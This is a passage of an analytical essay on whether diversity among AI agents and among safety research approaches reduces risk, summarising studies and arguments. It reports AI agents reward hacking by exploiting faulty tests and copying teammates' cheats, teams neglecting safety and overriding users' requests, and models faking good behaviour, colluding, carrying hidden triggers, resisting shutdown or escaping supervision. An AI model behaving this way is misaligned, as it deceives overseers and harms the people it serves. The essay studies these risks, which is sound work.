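Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested their idea by having language models debate ten ethical questions. An earlier version of the paper, *Agentic Neurodivergence as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), lists the questions, which include whether to ban factory farming, whether to restrict speech to combat misinformation, and how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation".

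Two groups of models debated the questions. The first contained models that the researchers class as proprietary, including ChatGPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Grok and Meta's LLaMA, and a human expert in AI ethics tried to change their positions. The second contained open models, which anyone can download. The researchers instructed two of these, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, to provoke the others, and called them "red agents". Other roles included defending human interests, balancing ecology against the economy, and maximising efficiency.

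The participants took turns, and each model had a memory of ten comments. Red agents intervened 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the way through. A debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments in total.

A program gave each comment a stability score. Forty per cent of the score depended on how well the comment's meaning fitted the recent discussion. Changes in emotional tone and text complexity since the agent's previous comment counted for 30 per cent each. If an agent's score fell below a threshold, the program recorded a change of opinion. It attributed the change to a red agent if the timing and content of that agent's comments suggested influence.

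The proprietary models rarely changed their opinions by this measure, stayed positive in tone and kept to a few clusters of ideas. The open models changed theirs often, mostly under the influence of the red agents, and their comments formed more than 12 clusters. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that the open models' diversity makes a group more resilient, because its members are less likely to converge on one harmful view.

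The score is a poor measure of opinion, since an agent can lower it by writing in a gloomier tone or more elaborate sentences. The threshold also varies by debate, because it is the median score minus half the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores). If the scores are symmetric around the median, a quarter of the comments fall below the threshold, however firm the agents' opinions are. However, the researchers kept the threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, so fewer comments would fall below it in a debate where most scores were high.

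The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness either. The open group had two red agents, both language models, while the proprietary group had one human red agent. According to the supplement, the second red agent is a likely reason for the open models' greater variability.

Above all, the experiment measured changes of opinion, not harm. The researchers rated how risky the proposals were, but no agent could carry one out, and none had to stop another from doing so. The open models' changes of opinion also suggest that two agents instructed to be subversive can sway many of the others, which would be dangerous if the others were supposed to restrain them.

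### All fail or one fails

The supplement also contains a mathematical claim that the chance of all agents turning harmful falls exponentially as their number grows, "assuming orthogonal objectives", meaning unrelated goals. If each of n agents independently has a probability p of turning harmful, the chance that all of them do is pⁿ. With 100 agents and a 1 per cent chance for each, that is 10⁻²⁰⁰. But the chance that at least one turns harmful is 63 per cent, as with the hundred variants in the earlier example.

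AI agents with unrelated goals can still fail together, because they may have learned from the same text, run on the same faulty software or read the same misleading message. Bostrom has also argued that agents with very different final goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Models from different companies already share many errors, so it is optimistic to assume that their failures would be independent.

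The table shows what happens when 100 agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of turning harmful, share some or all of that risk. In the middle row, a common flaw has a 0.5 per cent chance of making every agent harmful, and the rest of each agent's risk is independent.

| 100 agents | At least one harmful | More than half harmful | All harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | Negligible | Negligible |
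| Half the risk shared | 40% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Always fail together | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Making AI systems more different from one another lowers the chance that they all turn harmful but raises the chance that at least one does. Whether this is safer depends on how many harmful systems it would take to cause a disaster.

Using many different AI systems helps prevent disasters that would require many of them to fail or act together. An AI that wanted to hide a fraud from 20 independent auditors would need all of them to miss it or stay silent. If hospitals used many different systems to choose treatments, one bad system could injure patients only at the hospitals that used it. A group of AIs that tried to take over a country's administration would probably need to control most of its offices.

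Other disasters require only one agent. It could publish the recipe for a dangerous pathogen, leak a secret or attack a power station. The other 99 can't make people forget the recipe, so in such cases it helps little that the group as a whole has survived.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues expect well-behaved agents to counteract harmful ones. Suppose one harmful agent is enough to cause a disaster unless the others stop it. A hundred independent agents would then be as safe as a single unchecked agent only if they stopped about 99 per cent of harmful agents in time. Good defences might achieve this against an ordinary cyberattack, but probably not against an attack nobody had seen before.

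The calculation treats a harmful agent as equally dangerous whether it is alone or one of a hundred. If power is divided equally and each agent can do damage only in proportion to its power, the expected damage is the same in both cases. A hundred agents have a hundred times as many chances to fail, but each failure does a hundredth of the damage. Dividing power reduces the expected damage if damage grows faster than power, for instance because a dominant AI could prevent people from ever correcting its mistakes. It increases the expected damage if even a weak agent could cause a catastrophe.

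### The unilateralist's curse

Even an agent with good aims can cause a disaster by acting alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences but might also help someone build a weapon. Most of the scientists think publishing is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

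All the scientists mean well, but their estimates of the benefits and risks differ. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Larger groups are more likely to take a harmful action because they are more likely to include someone who badly overestimates its value.

Suppose an action has a true value of −1, and each agent's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. One agent would act wrongly 16 per cent of the time. With five agents, at least one would do so 58 per cent of the time, and with 20, 97 per cent. If at least three of the five had to agree before any could act, the action would be taken only 3 per cent of the time.

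Bostrom and colleagues recommend that members of such a group lean towards conformity. The members could discuss the evidence before anyone acts, follow a vote, or assume that anyone who wants to act alone has probably overestimated the benefits. In the example, five agents that could not communicate would bring the risk back down to 16 per cent if each acted only when its estimate was above about 0.8.

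This advice conflicts with the idea of an ecosystem without central control, in which agents pursue different aims and nobody enforces a common decision. Agents with different values would disagree even with perfect information, so discussion might not stop the one that most wanted to act.

Variety among AI systems can be useful or harmful depending on the rule for combining their decisions, which people can often choose. Suppose three different systems review proposed actions, and each independently misses 10 per cent of the harmful ones. About 27 per cent of harmful actions go ahead if any one system can give permission, but only 0.1 per cent do if all three must agree. Requiring agreement also lets a single mistaken system block a useful action. If each wrongly rejects 2 per cent of harmless actions, the three together block about 6 per cent. That trade-off is reasonable for irreversible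 actions but would be a nuisance for routine ones.

### Agents that copy one another

The calculations so far assume that one agent's behaviour doesn't affect another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when agents can see one another's work. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents.

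The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests. An agent that couldn't complete a task under the rules was supposed to stop and explain why. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' programs, which usually showed whether each had been accepted or rejected.

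The table gives results from several of the experiments. All of these agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, plus the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

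If 16 agents each cheated independently 4 per cent of the time, all 16 would almost never cheat together. But if one accepted cheat gives each of the other 15 a 94 per cent chance of cheating, all 15 will cheat in about 40 per cent of such cases. The exponential protection disappears because the agents are no longer independent.

Even in teams with an empty record, where agents had no earlier cheating to copy, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Vaid traced most of this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When the instructions included this sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record when it was left out.

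Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Each network also contained 64 planted agents, a quarter of the population, that always submitted honest work. The cheat still spread among the others. When the honest agents also posted warnings, cheating after three rounds was 12 per cent instead of 30. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

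Vaid did not mix different models in any live team or network, but did show an accepted cheat to several other models, one at a time. Seeing the cheat raised cheating in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A mixed team might therefore resist a cheat that would spread through a team of copies of one model. But adding a different model helps only if that model is less susceptible, and it can be hard to know which models are. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

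### Teams that neglect safety

Agents can also make a group less safe without copying any bad behaviour. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. They tested five Claude models in turn, and each team consisted of copies of a single model.

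In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95 per cent would alone bring the average cost to $1,445.

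In one condition a single agent did the whole job, and in another a manager divided it among eight programmers. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or in one kind of team, evidently doesn't predict how safe other teams of that model will be.

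Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer concentrated on its own part, so teams tested the finished program less often and found fewer dangers. Agents that did find a danger were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task but explained the results for news articles less well.

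Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. This is a reason to doubt any plan that relies on agents checking one another, although copies of one model may be worse at it than different models would be. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one agent the authority to enforce them. Using different models would not remove the need for this, because nine different models could each leave safety to the others.

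*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday situations in which agents work for different people who share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. The study tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some teams stalled as they grew.

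Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent with many, but in their summary of the results they don't compare mixed teams with teams of copies. The remedies they found also varied by case. A team leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget, while food orders went better when agents had to read their messages before ordering.

Some evidence for mixing comes from traffic. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that the same warning had opposite effects on AI agents and people. Copies of one model predict other drivers' choices in similar ways, so a shared forecast can send them all down the same road. Groups of people and agents together had shorter travel times overall than groups of agents alone, but the benefit was unequal. In one mixed condition, people's travel times averaged 44 minutes and agents' averaged 80. With other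 messages, copies of the same model spread out fairly evenly, so their similarity caused crowding only in some conditions.

These experiments show that adding agents can make a group less safe, even when each behaves well alone. They provide much less evidence about the effect of replacing copies with different models. To test the neurodivergence proposal, researchers would need to compare mixed groups with equally large groups of copies and measure how much harm each group does.

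### One AI or many

Beren Millidge's essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (January 2026) names the two sides of a wider dispute. Monotheists hope for one supremely capable AI with the right values, while polytheists prefer many AIs, none strong enough to rule the others.

A single AI would have no rivals to race against. It could also prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system, which would remove the risk that one failure among many systems is enough to cause disaster. But safety would depend on getting its values right at the first attempt, and on who had chosen them. If it had a serious flaw, no other system would be strong enough to correct it. Relying on a single AI is therefore sensible only if the chance of failure is extremely small.

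With many AIs, people could compare the systems, switch between them and use some to investigate the others. It would also be harder for one company or government to seize power. But this arrangement depends on the AIs remaining roughly equal. If one could improve itself much faster than the others, it might soon displace them.

A balance among AIs might also fail to protect people. In the late nineteenth century, the great powers of Europe kept one another in check while dividing most of Africa among themselves. AIs with different aims might likewise find it easier to divide resources than to fight over them. People would then benefit only if some powerful AIs wanted them to or needed their cooperation.

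Competition could also change what the AIs are like. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection, because they vary, new versions inherit features from old ones, and some kinds spread more than others. Companies and armed forces under pressure from rivals will tend to adopt whatever systems give them an advantage, and to supervise them less. Hendrycks expects this to favour AIs that are selfish in the biologist's sense, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. An AI that breaks rules undetected may earn more than an honest one, and so be copied more.

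Even a modest advantage would be enough for unscrupulous systems to take over a market. If they begin with 1 per cent of it and grow 10 per cent faster than the others in each round of competition, they will have half of it after about 48 rounds. The diversity meant to keep the population safe would have introduced the type that took it over. A plant with dormant seeds avoids this outcome because each generation produces a new mix of dormant and germinating seeds, but a market has no such mechanism unless regulators or buyers create one.

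The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection need not produce selfishness. They compare the development of AI to domestication. Wolves evolved to look after themselves, but people bred dogs for traits such as docility. Developers and customers also choose which AI systems to copy, and they can look ahead, which natural selection cannot do. Even in a ruthless market, they may prefer obedient, harmless systems, since few people want to buy a machine that works against them.

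This is a good reply to the claim that competition must make AIs selfish, but domestication works only on traits that the breeder can see. A breeder soon learns which dogs bite, but a customer may not notice that an AI has cheated. In Vaid's experiments, the automatic check accepted cheating programs because they passed the tests. Buyers may also want a system that serves them in ways that harm other people. Much therefore depends on how well people can inspect AI systems before copying them, and on whether anyone represents the people whom a buyer's choice would harm.

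Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that advanced AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. A single dominant AI could also escape supervision, but with a hundred independent designs, there would be a hundred chances for one to escape.

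## Should AI safety research itself be spread over many approaches?

Nobody knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI system will be safe. Researchers are working on many possible methods, and funders have to decide whether to support a wide range of them or concentrate on the most promising.

### The case for a portfolio

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) recommends that different teams work from different assumptions, because nobody knows what algorithms or goals future systems will have. A team that expects future systems to resemble today's can test safety methods on current ones, while a team that expects something new may learn more from theory. Teams can also differ on whether to define a concept such as harm directly or let a system learn it from people, and on whether to build one unified system or many separate parts that check one another.

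On this view, a project with controversial assumptions can be worth funding if the assumptions are reasonable and nobody else is exploring them. Krakovna says this of MIRI's research and also mentions the idea of a grant lottery, in which funders would discard weak proposals and choose among the rest at random. This would keep the funders' assumptions from deciding every grant.

Later events give the argument some support, because work that began under one set of assumptions turned out to be useful under another. Krakovna's list of neglected possibilities doesn't include language models, which now dominate AI. But Krakovna also discusses a method that used human feedback to teach an AI to do a backflip, and that method became a standard way of tuning language models. Still, this example is a single success picked out in hindsight, and it doesn't show how many other projects produced nothing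 useful.

### When does splitting the effort win?

One objection is that finance is a poor analogy. Investors accept a lower average return in exchange for less variance, but safety researchers want to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible and don't value lower variance for its own sake. On this view, the best allocation depends on how much each extra researcher would add to each approach. That could favour concentration, because people find it hard to make progress alone and a half-finished safety method may be useless.

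In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) analyses this choice with a story about chemists trying to find a molecule's structure. They all pick the more promising of two methods, and all fail because only the other method would have worked.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches. There is a 40 per cent chance that approach A is workable and a 30 per cent chance that B is, but they can't both be. With diminishing returns, the first few researchers add the most. If n people work on an approach whose chance of being workable is P, let their chance of success be

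P(1 − 2^(−n/20)).

Twenty researchers then achieve half of what is possible, and 40 achieve three-quarters. With a threshold, fewer than 60 researchers achieve nothing, and 60 or more achieve everything possible.

| Researchers on A and B | Chance of success, diminishing returns | Chance of success, threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 38.8% | 40% |
| 60 and 40 | 57.5% | 40% |
| 50 and 50 | 57.6% | 0% |

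With diminishing returns, the best split is about 54 to 46, even though A is more promising. With the threshold, no split beats putting everyone on A. But a field of 120 could fully staff both approaches and would have a 70 per cent chance of success, so the argument for concentration weakens as a field grows.

Splitting wins in this example partly because the approaches work in different circumstances. If B were workable only when A was, an even split with diminishing returns would succeed 37.3 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for concentrating on A.

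Kitcher points out that ambition can spread researchers out. Suppose everyone wants a prize, and each person on the successful approach has an equal chance of winning it. If there are diminishing returns, some people will leave the crowded approach for the neglected one. In the example, they would split about 61 to 39, which gives a 57.4 per cent chance of success, almost the best possible. If there is a threshold, nobody gains by moving alone, so the head of a laboratory or a funder would have to move a whole group.

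These calculations treat researchers as interchangeable, but someone who is very good at interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) may be much less useful in another area. Moving that person for the sake of balance could do more harm than good. It may be easier to diversify by recruiting new people with different skills.

### Why research is not bet-hedging

The argument for bet-hedging relies on compounding growth, where one generation without survivors ends the lineage. Research results need not compound this way, since a failed project wastes time and money but doesn't erase the findings of other projects.

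If one success is enough, projects with more variable results can even be the better choice. Suppose a safety method has to reach a quality of 10 to prevent a catastrophe. A cautious project always reaches 6. A long shot has a 10 per cent chance of reaching 10 and otherwise achieves nothing, so its average is 1. Ten independent long shots have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one solution, whereas no number of cautious projects will produce one. The cautious projects would look better if partial protection were also useful.

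The long shots are a good choice only if people can recognise a success. Kitcher assumes that the chemists can tell whether an answer is correct, but a safety method can appear to work when it doesn't. Trying more approaches therefore requires stricter tests, because if ten useless approaches each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by mistake, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

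In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that using AI agents to do alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments. They argue that this could happen even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone, because many of the tasks are hard to supervise.

### Safeguards that share a weakness

Once researchers have several methods, developers can use them together, so that one failure need not cause a disaster. Engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they always coincided.

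Dung and Mai ask which conditions could defeat each of seven alignment techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another AI's ratings, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a more capable model under a less capable supervisor.
- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
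- In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for AIs, then uses the results to train stronger AIs.
- Representation engineering changes the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

The table rearranges their results by condition.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
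|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the technique's costs | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AIs collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
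| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Lessons from alignment training carry over in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six weaknesses, and RLHF has five of them. These techniques are also among the easiest to add to current models, so developers could well combine all three and gain little protection. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which several standard training methods, used together, failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

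Debate and representation engineering are more complementary. The only weakness they clearly share is the last one in the table, though it is unresolved what debate would cost. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, but nobody has shown that debate works in an advanced general-purpose system.

Even this pair could fail if models both faked good behaviour, which could defeat representation engineering, and colluded, which could defeat debate. The two could easily coincide, because a model that hides its aims from people may also be more willing to collude.

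Dung and Mai advise researchers to favour techniques that fail in different circumstances, often even when other techniques are more reliable. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. If a second safeguard fails 5 per cent of the time, but only when the first also fails, both fail 5 per cent of the time. If the second instead fails 30 per cent of the time, independently of the first, both fail 3 per cent of the time.

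They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to a training method that made resistance less likely. But someone would have to develop that method before it was needed, when it might seem to have little use.

The table records two researchers' judgements, not measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and they count extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, but their table is more favourable on all three points. The analysis leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which might catch failures that training methods miss. It gives good reason to check for shared weaknesses, but it doesn't show how likely the approaches are to fail together.

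### How is the effort divided now?

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) counts safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences. The yearly total rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025. Of the 2,328 papers up to mid-2026, 657 were about interpretability and 457 about alignment training. Only 27 were about agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, and only 9 were about control, which aims to prevent harm even from AIs with bad intentions.

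Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a similar pattern in 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) made up 72 per cent of the papers. The share on agent foundations fell from 17.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent. The number of papers on the subject rose slightly, from six to about eight, but almost all the growth was in other areas.

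Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned that so few of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups. Only 11 per cent did so in their abstracts, and none named Black communities. This is partly due to their definitions, which place most research on social bias under ethics instead of safety. Even so, a portfolio can include many technical methods and still cover only some of the harms.

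Both counts miss research that appears only in blog posts and reports, so they probably understate some topics. Arb Research includes blog posts in its review of the field, but acknowledges that the review mostly captures work on problems that are easy to write papers about. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts staff instead of papers, and also finds the most people in empirical work on topics such as language-model alignment and robustness.

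These figures don't prove that the field is too concentrated. Two interpretability projects may rest on different assumptions, and projects in separate categories may share the same ones. Nobody has measured how much an extra researcher would add in each area, which the calculation with two approaches requires.

Some of the field may be spread too thinly. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) records 24 new organisations in 2024, many of them specialist groups of one to five people. If an approach needs a large team to produce anything useful, several tiny groups may achieve less than one bigger group.

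Projects with different methods can also fail together if they depend on the same donor. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX's Future Fund gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety research in 2022, but stopped paying when FTX collapsed that November. Some recipients had to return money. Since then, governments have become major funders, so the field depends less on a few philanthropists.

AI systems now do some alignment research, and they too can focus on the same few ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model under a weak supervisor. A team whose agents each began with a different research direction improved faster and got better final results than a team without assigned directions, whose agents soon converged on a few methods.

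This is unusually direct evidence for spreading research effort, but the problem was narrow and had a clear numerical score. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a larger commercial model, they found no clear improvement.

Anthropic found more crowding in later work, when its agents looked for ways to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that 98 per cent of the methods the agents proposed used the same published technique. The agents still outscored human researchers, who had no chance to test and revise their ideas. The paper also reports that starting the agents from human-written ideas did not improve their results. The benefit in April may therefore have come more from the differences between the starting directions than from the quality of any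 one of them, but neither experiment tested this.
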